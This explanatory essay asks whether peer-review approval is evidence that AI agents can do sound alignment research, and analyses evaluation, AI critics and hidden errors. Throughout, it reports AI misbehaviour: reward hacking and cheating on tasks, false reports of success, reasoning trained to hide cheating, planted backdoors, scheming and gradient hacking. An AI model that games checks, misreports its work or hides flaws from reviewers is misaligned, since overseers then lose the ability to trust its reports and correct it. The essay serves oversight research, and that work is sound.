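# Why passing peer review is weak evidence that an AI system can do alignment research

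## What a reviewer's approval can and cannot show

In peer review, the editors of a journal or conference send a manuscript to a few experts in its field, most of them unpaid, who report on its merits and recommend for or against publication. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) calls the practice a cornerstone of quality assurance in research. In machine learning, the main venues are conferences. One of the largest, NeurIPS, received 30,709 submissions in 2026 and assigned about three reviewers to each (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*).

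AI systems now write some of the papers that reviewers accept. The AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI, was an early case, and AI laboratories have since used agents for AI safety research. Reviewers may be unable to tell this work from that of competent people, but whether that shows the systems are competent depends first on what reviewers can notice.

### What reviewers see, and for how long

Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, a reviewer receives a PDF with at most nine pages of main text, followed by references, optional appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility. The conference encourages authors to add a ZIP file of code and data, but reviewers do not have to open it. The handbook's guidance on supplementary material is "You are not required to read it, but you are welcome to."

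Reviewers then score the paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, give an overall mark from 1 to 6, and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Only the quality score covers technical soundness. A confidence of 3 means that the reviewer is "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. A paper can therefore receive three favourable reviews from people who each said they did not check it closely. For theoretical papers, NeurIPS (2026) wants reviewers to examine the core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

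Reviewers who have a paper's code usually browse it for missing details rather than evaluate it, according to Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) in *Position*. For 2019, *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) cites 1,315 NeurIPS reviews in which the reviewer found the code useful, and a survey of reviewers at ICML, another large conference, in which 18.3% had been able to look at code and found it useful. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) puts the 2019 count in the thousands, but that includes reviewers who only wished they could consult the code.

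Code matters because some errors leave no trace in the manuscript. Researchers are supposed to test a model on data that was not used to train it. If a script lets test data slip into training, the scores come out too high, and the paper does not reveal the mistake. Experiment logs, the records a program keeps while it trains and tests a model, would expose some of these problems. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that reviewers check these logs, which suggests that reviewers do not do so now. ICLR, a third large conference, does not re-run the benchmark experiments in its submissions, as *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) notes.

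Other sciences are not much stricter. *From policy to practice* (Ivimey-Cook, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 2025) examined 275 journals in ecology and evolution and found that 22.6% required authors to supply data for peer review and 20.7% required code. In materials science, *Journal research data policies in materials science* reports that 1.8% of journals require all data during review. A reviewer can always ask for raw data, and 200 of the 210 editors in *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* would back such a request, though few would make acceptance depend on it unless their journal already required sharing.

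Most estimates of how long a review takes rely on reviewers' own recollection. In *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey of reviewers across the sciences, the median for a first review was four hours, with half the answers between three and six. *A billion-dollar donation* lists earlier surveys with typical figures of 5, 6 and 8.5 hours, and notes that people tend to overestimate how long they work. *Inside The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025) reports a median of eight hours at The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. Arbuzov and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that a proper NeurIPS review takes only two hours. In Bogner and Verdecchia's survey of 120 software engineering reviewers, 110 named workload as an obstacle to better reviews, 64 said they receive papers too far from their expertise, and 82 complained that the other reviews of the same paper are often shallow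 or very short.

### Why laboratories want to automate alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and checking whether they do. Examples include retraining a model to stop flattering its users, building a test for deception, and studying a network's internal workings. The field is small. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article from an AI news outlet, gives an estimate of about 100 people working full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many by 2025.

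The case for automating alignment research is mainly about speed. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that AI labour could accelerate the development of more capable AI, and that safety work will fall behind if it still depends on slow, scarce human labour. As an intermediate goal, he proposes building AI that safely does alignment research at the level of the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it would help with everything that comes after. Anthropic also wants automation to "let safety research keep pace".

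An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an AI agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine of them, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a workspace, a forum shared with the others and a server that returned a score for every idea. Their task was to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. In 800 combined hours, and for about $18,000, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could reach. Two human researchers had closed 23% in seven days.

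Anthropic picked this problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The company expects that evaluating results, more than producing ideas, could become the bottleneck. There is also no agreed test of whether an AI system is ready to do alignment research. When Transformer asked alignment researchers what checks they use to decide this, they could not name any. Peer review at least already exists, and researchers know how to run it.

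### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

The statement that reviewers cannot distinguish machine-made papers from human ones can mean any of the following:

- **Reviewers cannot name the author's kind.** Given a mixture of papers, they guess "human" or "machine" no better than a coin would.
- **Reviewers give equal scores.** Machine-made papers get the same marks as human ones, on average or across the whole range.
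- **Reviewers accept at equal rates.** The same share of each group clears the bar.

Reviewers may be unable to tell machine-made papers from human ones, may give both the same average score, or may accept both at the same rate, and any one of these can be true without the others. Reviewers who have never knowingly read a machine-made paper may do no better than chance at identifying one, yet still score such papers lower because they notice weak experiments without connecting them to a machine. Reviewers may also recognise every machine-made paper by its style and score it as highly as the rest. And two groups of papers with different average scores can have the same acceptance rate if the scores differ only among papers well above or below the cut-off.

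Ordinary peer review gives no evidence about whether reviewers can tell if a person or a machine did the research. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from looking for the authors' identities, and its review form has no question about whether the research was done by a person or a machine. An acceptance there is evidence only about the paper's scores and the decision to accept it.

None of these senses of "indistinguishable" implies that the results are true. For example, test data might have leaked into training in 10 of 100 human papers and 40 of 100 machine-written ones, with no sign of it in the manuscripts. Reviewers who read only the manuscripts could do no better than chance at telling the two groups apart, score them alike and accept equal shares of both, even though the machine-written group has four times as many false results. Even if both groups had the same number of false results, the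 reviews would not show whether that number was 10 or 40.

### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

Call a paper sound if its results are true and support the conclusions drawn from them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of a favourable review. It is simplest in odds, the probability that the paper is sound divided by the probability that it is not, so that 50% becomes odds of 1 and 80% becomes odds of 4:

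posterior odds of soundness = prior odds of soundness × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

The prior odds are a reader's odds that a paper is sound before the review, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be after the paper passes. P(pass | sound) is the share of sound papers that reviewers pass, and P(pass | unsound) is the share of unsound papers that they pass. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second.

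Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 200 papers are sound, and that reviewers pass 50% of the sound papers and 30% of the unsound ones. Then 80 papers pass, 50 of them sound, so a reader's confidence that a paper is sound should rise from 50% to 62.5% after it passes. The table adds two other invented sets of pass rates and a reader who starts out more sceptical.

| Sound papers that pass | Unsound papers that pass | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass, from 50% | Belief after a pass, from 20% |
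|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 1.67 | 62.5% | 29% |
| 25% | 25% | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% | 71% |

The middle row describes a venue that rejects three papers in four but whose approval is no evidence of soundness. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions, but we can't tell from that rate alone which row it belongs in. We also can't tell from the experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, because these measured how far reviewers agree, "not whether they are right", as Arbuzov and colleagues put it.

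A study of indistinguishability instead compares the pass rate of machine-made papers with that of human ones. Those rates can match even when soundness differs greatly. Suppose 80% of the human papers are sound and 20% of the machine-made ones are. Reviewers who pass half of all papers, sound or not, will pass half of each group. Reviewers who pass 50% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones, as in the first row, will pass 46% of the human papers and 34% of the machine-made ones, but a small study will probably miss that difference. With 40 papers in each group, a conventional significance test would detect it about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five takes roughly 260 papers in each group.

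Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have found one, and the same formula can be used to calculate how informative it is. With 40 papers a side, "no significant difference" occurs about 95% of the time if the two groups are equally sound and about 80% of the time if they differ as much as in this example. The likelihood ratio in favor of equal soundness is therefore only about 1.2. With 260 papers a side, it is almost 5. But adding papers doesn't help if the reviewers pass sound and unsound work equally often.

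### Judging the work and judging where it came from

The pass rates in the formula depend on who writes the papers as well as on the venue. Carlsmith's distinction between output-focused and process-focused evaluation helps to show why. An evaluation is output-focused to the extent that it examines the work itself, and process-focused to the extent that it relies on what is known about who made the work and how. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and try to follow the claims, or can consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and the review it went through. Peer review involves both kinds of evaluation, since the reviewer examines an output, while a reader who trusts a paper because it passed relies on a process.

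Most real judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent one, and the same details would be much weaker evidence. In Carlsmith's other example, which is closer to research, an employer's checks may catch the bugs an honest programmer leaves by accident but miss the ones a programmer hides on purpose. The checks are therefore adequate only if the employer also has grounds to think that nobody is hiding bugs.

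An author who can make unsound work look convincing raises P(pass | unsound) and pulls the ratio towards 1. A ratio measured on papers by people therefore may not hold for papers by AI agents, even with the same reviewers and the same form. Carlsmith points out that there is often good evidence that human colleagues are mostly trying to do good research, and such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. It would have to come from studying how the system behaves on tasks where people can check the answers, or from tools that reveal what it is trying to do, and a reviewer at a conference with anonymous submissions has neither.

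People who accept all of this still disagree about how to judge automated alignment research. Some think judging research is easier than doing it, so capable reviewers, with AI help where they need it, can vet AI-generated work much as they vet their colleagues' work. Others argue that when approval decides which work survives, the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers cannot see. A third group wants to replace reading, wherever possible, with tests whose outcome the author cannot influence.

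## The case for relying on reviewers: judging research is easier than doing it

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued for relying on reviewers in a December 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wanted AI systems to produce most alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it. That plan saves labour only if judging the research is easier than producing it. Leike thinks it is, and calls this "a very general principle that holds across many domains", including alignment research.

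His first examples are formal problems. The satisfiability problem is to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that make a logical formula true. Fifty variables allow about a quadrillion combinations, but anyone can check a given combination by putting its values into the formula. Most computer scientists believe that many such problems have no fast general solution method, even though proposed solutions are quick to check. This is the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

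Leike finds the same gap in everyday life. Spectators can usually tell who is ahead in a chess game they could never have played. Shoppers can compare two smartphones, including how they feel in the hand, without knowing how to build one. Employers spend far less time assessing work than employees spend doing it. If those assessments were uninformative, promotions and firings would be close to random, and companies that skipped the assessments would outcompete the rest.

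Academic research is a harder case, as Leike admits. Non-experts often make funding decisions, and plenty of weak work gets money. But he sees a real signal in the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. By his figures, the committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions, and on 94% for papers good enough for an oral or spotlight presentation. He calls this "an incredibly high agreement rate" given that, by his estimate, writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12 hours in total.

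He concludes only that judging is easier than writing "at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS". For alignment research, he treats the result as suggestive. He argues that if reviewers agreeing no more often than chance would count against automating alignment research, then agreement above chance has to count somewhat in favour.

Leike also argues that people who distrust AI-written research can't simply reject his principle. If alignment research is as hard to judge as to produce, a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and every company building advanced AI would have to find its own solution. Anyone who expects human researchers to make progress together already assumes they can recognise good work. Carlsmith agrees, but points out that the assumption covers only work by humans.

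Under the plan, reviewers can discard whatever they can't evaluate, so they don't need to understand everything an AI system produces. Leike imagines a system whose code relies on a certain number being prime. The system has a reliable "intuition" that the number is prime but can't give any evidence. An AI assistant points out the gap, and the reviewers discard the code, even though it may have been fine. Leike thinks wasting some good work is acceptable because an automated researcher doesn't have to compete in a market. Such reviewers would pass few sound papers and even fewer unsound ones, so a pass would be strong evidence that a paper is sound, but only if reviewers notice when they have failed to evaluate something.

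### Which research people judge well

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, which he calls "number go up," success means improving a clear measurement, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. Some alignment work is of this kind. Researchers can try to reduce how often a model flatters users or cheats on tasks, and Anthropic's nine AARs worked on a problem with a single score.

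In normal science, such as biology or physics, evaluation takes more judgement. Scientists ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. Carlsmith is hopeful about this kind of evaluation because scientists have a good record of reaching agreement and making progress. He attributes that record to continued testing against new data and to formal methods such as mathematics. Where one of these is weak, progress is slower. Economists often can't run controlled experiments, for example, and some debates in theoretical physics yield no testable predictions.

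Much alignment research looks like normal science to Carlsmith. In one of his examples, researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned more broadly. In another, researchers trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that this hid its cheating without stopping it. Other teams can repeat such experiments, vary the conditions and look inside the network, and they can do so quickly because the work runs on computers. Carlsmith therefore thinks that researchers have better experimental access to AI models than neuroscientists have to the brain.

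The third kind, conceptual research, is work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and forecasts of the far future are standard examples. In alignment, the category includes theories of what an agent is and accounts of how an AI system might become dangerous. Carlsmith excludes abstract work that people can test in other ways, such as Einstein's theory of relativity, which physicists could check with mathematics and observation.

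Carlsmith is much less hopeful about conceptual research, because experts in these fields keep disagreeing for a very long time. He proposes automating experimental work first and using it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the system to reproduce them. Some conceptual work remains in any case, because someone has to combine many experimental results into a judgement of whether an AI system is safe enough to use, and he regards that task as at least partly conceptual.

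His optimism about normal science supports peer review less than it may seem to. The good record belongs to whole fields, where other scientists tested the predictions and ran further experiments, sometimes for decades. A conference reviewer spends a few hours reading the paper and has almost none of that evidence.

### What AI critics add

Leike expected people to have AI help with some of this judging. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he described "scalable oversight" as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. The same year, he told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that if an AI assistant points to a suspected bug, a person only has to check whether the bug is real, which is much easier than finding every bug in the program. In an experiment that Leike cites in his 2022 essay, model-written critiques helped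 people find 50% more flaws than they found alone.

A reviewer can confirm a critic's objection by reading the passage in question. But when the critic reports no problems, there is no specific passage to check, so the reviewer has to know how often the critic misses problems.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI systems available in the first half of 2026. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. The best system made 512 comments, about seven for each planted error it caught. Some of the other comments may describe real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

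For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. On a combined measure, an AI reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had raised. The AI reviewers could also open the code submitted with most of the papers, which human reviewers rarely do.

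However, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, and they often misunderstood a subfield's methods or exaggerated minor problems. Different AI reviewers also raised the same points far more often than different humans did (21% overlap compared with 3%), so adding an AI reviewer contributes fewer new criticisms than adding a human one.

A good critic helps only if the person reading the criticism judges better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and ten unfamiliar science and technology topics. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. In the comparison, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one. The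 researchers also used weaker AI models as judges.

| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, by weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The three gains were statistically significant, and the two falls were not. Debate clearly helped people. By design, about half of them had started with a false belief about the topic. But individuals who had read a debate were still right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. A reviewer of an AI-written paper is also more like the people with one adviser than those who read a debate, since the paper argues for a single conclusion and nobody argues against it.

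*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports more accurate results on an easier task, checking 1,918 AI-written sentences against the web. An AI checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. When the researchers accepted the AI's high-confidence verdicts and gave people the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found.

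Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. As they gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A conference that gives reviewers an AI critic might therefore do better to show them the suspect passages without a recommendation.

Conferences have started trying AI assistance on live submissions. AAAI, a large AI conference, added one AI review to each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which respondents rated these reviews above human ones for spotting technical errors. Among reviewers and more senior committee members, 46.6% said the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their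 evaluation of the paper.

In 2026, ICML ran a randomised trial of a narrower kind of help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers who could use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews with reviewers who could not use it at all. The acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the average scores were almost identical. Neither group was allowed to ask AI for criticisms, so the trial doesn't show what effect an AI critic would have. Of the survey respondents who were banned from using AI, 22.5% said they had used it anyway.

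In an experiment NeurIPS planned for 2026, reviewers work with a language model, and the area chairs who oversee the reviewing assess the resulting reviews. That will measure how good the reviews look to experienced people. None of these trials measured whether reviewers with AI help pass fewer unsound papers, which would raise the likelihood ratio.

### Limits that supporters concede

Leike lists exceptions to his principle. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise the encrypted file as one. Some markets fail for the same reason. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in the pills without a laboratory, so sellers flood the market with poor products. A reviewer who can't run a paper's code is in a similar position.

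He also concedes that work designed to fool an evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A reviewer who doesn't know about this trick would read the training code and see nothing wrong. AI assistance may not help reviewers enough. In earlier experiments summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), every oversight method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

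Another exception is work that nobody can safely run. If a program might contain an attack on the computer that runs it, reviewers have to read its code before running it. Leike suspects that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can predict every program's behavior from its code.

Leike accepts that researchers or AI systems can optimize any proxy for good alignment research so hard that the results look compelling but are "fundamentally flawed", though he expects some proxies to stay useful for a while before that happens. Human approval has the same weakness when developers train on it. Leike told Wiblin that a system trained on human feedback might learn "Don't write bugs that humans find" instead of learning not to write bugs at all.

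Leike has since moved to Anthropic and become more optimistic, though he now relies less on reviewers reading the research. In a January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*, he reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear standard of success and include alignment research, even though his team worked on them for much of 2025. But his team can now measure progress in several parts of alignment research, for instance by having one AI system try to provoke bad behaviour in another while a third judges the result. For the other parts, he suggests writing detailed scoring guides and having models replicate the most interesting findings many times.

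Leike still expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, since "it's our domain of expertise after all". In an April post on X about Anthropic's AARs, he wrote that most alignment research "is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating" (Leike, 2026). He gave this as the reason for having the AARs work on scalable oversight, where progress would let them take on problems that people can supervise only weakly.

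## The case against: work selected for approval hides its errors

The main argument against relying on reviewers starts from the same "fuzzy" tasks that worry Leike. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a laboratory could have humans check automated alignment research extensively and still become confident that a dangerous system is safe. Its four authors all work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

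They assume that none of the research agents is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An agent may still sometimes cheat on a task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores it, but no agent is trying to sabotage the research. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a programmer who hides bugs on purpose, or on the kind of backdoor that Leike concedes a reviewer would miss.

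Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next one. The research produces an overall safety assessment, which here is an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the laboratory deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. A laboratory that knows it has failed to make the next generation safe can stop, so the paper focuses on a laboratory that has failed but believes it has succeeded.

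### Tasks that people judge badly

Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though people may still judge them well. For example, almost everyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, but nobody can write down complete rules for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks they call hard to supervise, where people systematically misjudge the results. If reviewers erred at random, a laboratory could add more of them and go with the majority, but this won't help much when reviewers share a bias, because most of them will make the same mistake.

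Alignment researchers face such a task whenever they decide what a measurement means. They can't give an advanced AI system a real chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they use proxy measures such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a network's internal workings. Then they have to judge how much the results reveal about a system in real use. Combining many results into one assessment is also hard to check. Even work that looks well defined requires such judgements. For example, an agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build situations that might provoke them, interpret the transcripts and decide what to report.

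Splitting the work into smaller questions, as some forms of AI debate do, may help people judge it. But some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the next generation of agents. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether that holds for alignment research.

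### Why an agent's errors may be harder to find

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that AI agents' errors will be harder for reviewers to catch.

**Optimisation for approval.** Developers train agents partly on human feedback, so the agents learn to produce work that people rate highly. When tasks are hard to supervise, people also rate some wrong answers highly, so the errors that survive training will resemble the ones people miss. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay about a disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes the same effect in consumer goods. A fault that buyers don't notice doesn't affect sales, so the manufacturer has no reason to fix it. The essay says that most goods have such faults, and that Christiano thinks they are rare.

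AI agents may make mistakes that are unfamiliar to reviewers. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could recognise a test from details that no reviewer would check.

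Copies of one model share their weights, training data and training process, so they tend to make mistakes in the same places. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped far more than those of human reviewers.

Agents can write papers faster than people can read them, which pressures reviewers to hurry. A safety assessment may also draw on so many results that nobody knows which ones depend on each other.

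A method for aligning a superintelligent system might rely on concepts people don't have, or on patterns an AI has learned from vast amounts of data, so reviewers might be unable to follow the argument for it. Leike would have reviewers discard whatever they can't evaluate. That keeps them from accepting a bad argument, but it leaves the laboratory without a solution if reviewers can't evaluate any of the workable ones.

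Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow when agents start to invent the measures as well as the methods. People chose the score that Anthropic's nine AARs worked to improve. If an agent had designed a score with a subtle flaw, all later work that used it would have inherited the flaw.

### How approval can rise while reliability falls

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents write 1,000 drafts, of which 700 are sound, 150 have an obvious flaw and 150 have a hidden one. Reviewers pass every sound draft and catch 90% of the obvious flaws but only 10% of the hidden ones. Then 850 drafts pass, and 150 of those, or 17.6%, are flawed. Review has removed half of the flawed drafts, but it has also raised the share of flaws that are hidden from 50% to 90%.

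The laboratory now trains the agents on the reviewers' verdicts, and the obvious flaws disappear. The agents may have learned to do the work properly or to produce flaws that reviewers miss. The table shows these two extremes.

| | Sound drafts | Obvious flaws | Hidden flaws | Drafts that pass | Flawed share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 700 | 150 | 150 | 85% | 17.6% |
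| After training, every obvious flaw has become a hidden one | 700 | 0 | 300 | 97% | 27.8% |
| After training, the agents no longer make the obvious mistakes | 850 | 0 | 150 | 98.5% | 13.7% |

If every obvious flaw becomes a hidden one, approval rises from 85% to 97% while the approved papers become less reliable. If the agents really improve, approval rises to 98.5%, which would be hard to distinguish from 97% by pass rates alone. Most real cases would fall between these two. With these numbers, training makes the approved papers more reliable only if it removes, rather than hides, at least 72% of the obvious flaws.

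In both cases after training, reviewers pass all the sound drafts and 90% of the unsound ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.1, so a favourable review is almost no evidence of soundness. The approved papers in the last row are better only because the drafts were better before review. The laboratory needs evidence about how the agents work, or a check that finds hidden flaws, to know which row applies.

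The detective in Carlsmith's example has the same problem with Bob's alibi. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an innocent Bob would give a detailed and consistent story 80% of the time, and that a guilty Bob could invent one 5% of the time. The story then multiplies the odds of innocence by 16. If a guilty Bob could invent such a story as easily as an innocent Bob could remember one, the detail would not change the odds.

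Reviewers rely on similar signs. Clear prose, consistent tables and a full set of control experiments suggest a careful author, partly because a careless person would find them hard to produce. An AI agent can produce all of them quickly, whether or not the central result is right. The argument about Bob requires him to lie, but these signs are weaker evidence whenever unsound work can easily have the same convincing detail as sound work, even if the agent doesn't lie or mean any harm.

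### Why later correction may come too late

Whole fields have made mistaken judgements and recovered. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues credit the progress of science largely to this kind of correction, in which researchers build on a mistaken result, find that it doesn't work and revise it. The process works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology.

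Alignment may lack a safe way to find out that a result was wrong. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient is the most direct test, but the patient may die if the drug fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not hold in people.

Research on making AI more capable has many options between those extremes. A company that wants an AI to make money can train it on a pretend trading account, then on a real one, and eventually on the value of a whole business. The risk grows at each stage, but even a reckless company could learn from a failure and try again. It may be hard to judge whether a research idea is good, but the answer eventually shows up in benchmark scores. Alignment research can't rely on the equivalent test, which would mean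 deploying a misaligned superintelligence and adjusting the training after the catastrophe.

Carlsmith similarly argues that if an AI's mistake ruins a training run, the company loses money and starts another, but it may not get another attempt if a mistake leaves a critical flaw in the case for a system's safety. One reader of Carlsmith's essay was more pessimistic, suggesting that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. The reader argued that companies can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue, or by the economy's output of chips and electricity, while only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment.

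How serious this is depends partly on how gradually AI systems improve. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike expects the automated researcher to emerge from many small improvements to existing models, so that safeguards can develop along with it. If he is right, an error in one assessment might cause a minor incident before it could cause a disaster. A reader of Griffin's note found it reassuring that companies now release models more often and with smaller changes. But small steps help only if the flaw has visible effects while the system is still too weak to do much damage. Griffin considers the size of the steps one of the main points of disagreement, along with how much of what researchers learn from current models will apply to superhuman ones.

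### Ten papers that share one assumption

Even a collection of correct papers can lead to a wrong safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by agents, each with evidence that the next generation is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent evidence, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the "persona selection model", the theory that an AI assistant behaves like a human-like character the model learned from its training text. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

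The effect can be large. Suppose the next generation has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and ten papers each report one test of it. A harmless system always passes a test, and a schemer passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. Someone who sees ten passes would conclude that the chance the system is a schemer is about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is false, in which case a schemer would pass all of them. A schemer's chance of passing all ten rises from about 0.1% to about 10%, so a system that passes them has a 9% chance of being a schemer. The first calculation understated this risk by a factor of more than 90, even though every paper reported its result accurately and drew a reasonable conclusion from it.

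More papers of the same kind would hardly help, because even with 100 of them the chance of scheming would still be about 9%. One more test that didn't depend on the theory would cut it to about 5%. A laboratory with many agents can easily produce the 100 papers, but it may not know which assumption they share.

Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique to study a network's internals. Others come from the agents' common training, the human reviewers' shared biases or the concepts used across the field. Connections can also appear suddenly. For example, many papers might set aside the possibility that a model deliberately influences its own training (gradient hacking). If the next generation of models learns to do this, all those papers fail together.

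A laboratory could have an agent choose a few key papers for people to combine, but it would then rely on the agent to judge which papers matter, which is also hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues see more promise in borrowing from forecasting and safety engineering, where people already draw diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. But these diagrams can include only the connections somebody has noticed.

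In the online discussion of the paper, one reader compared this to the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had priced bundles of loans with models whose correlations came from a period when house prices only rose. The models worked well for that period and failed together when prices fell. The reader thought better methods for combining the evidence would not have helped, because nobody involved had reason to question how they had framed the problem. The reader also thought Bowkis and colleagues paid too little attention to this kind of mistake.

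### Replies to the argument

Human researchers also write for approval, because their jobs depend on publishing. The papers that survive peer review should therefore already contain more hidden errors than obvious ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human work has undetected errors, and claim only that the pressure is greater on AI agents. That is plausible, because a researcher receives relatively few judgments in a career, while a developer can train a model on an enormous number of them. But they don't measure the difference, and write only that reviewed AI research containing more errors than comparable human research "could be the case".

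They also concede that many present errors are fairly easy to catch. In developers' tests of two April 2026 models on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. These results show that AI agents sometimes make failed work look successful. The developers could count the false reports because they knew any report of success had to be false. In ordinary research nobody knows the answer in advance, so the errors that people catch give no reliable estimate of how many they miss.

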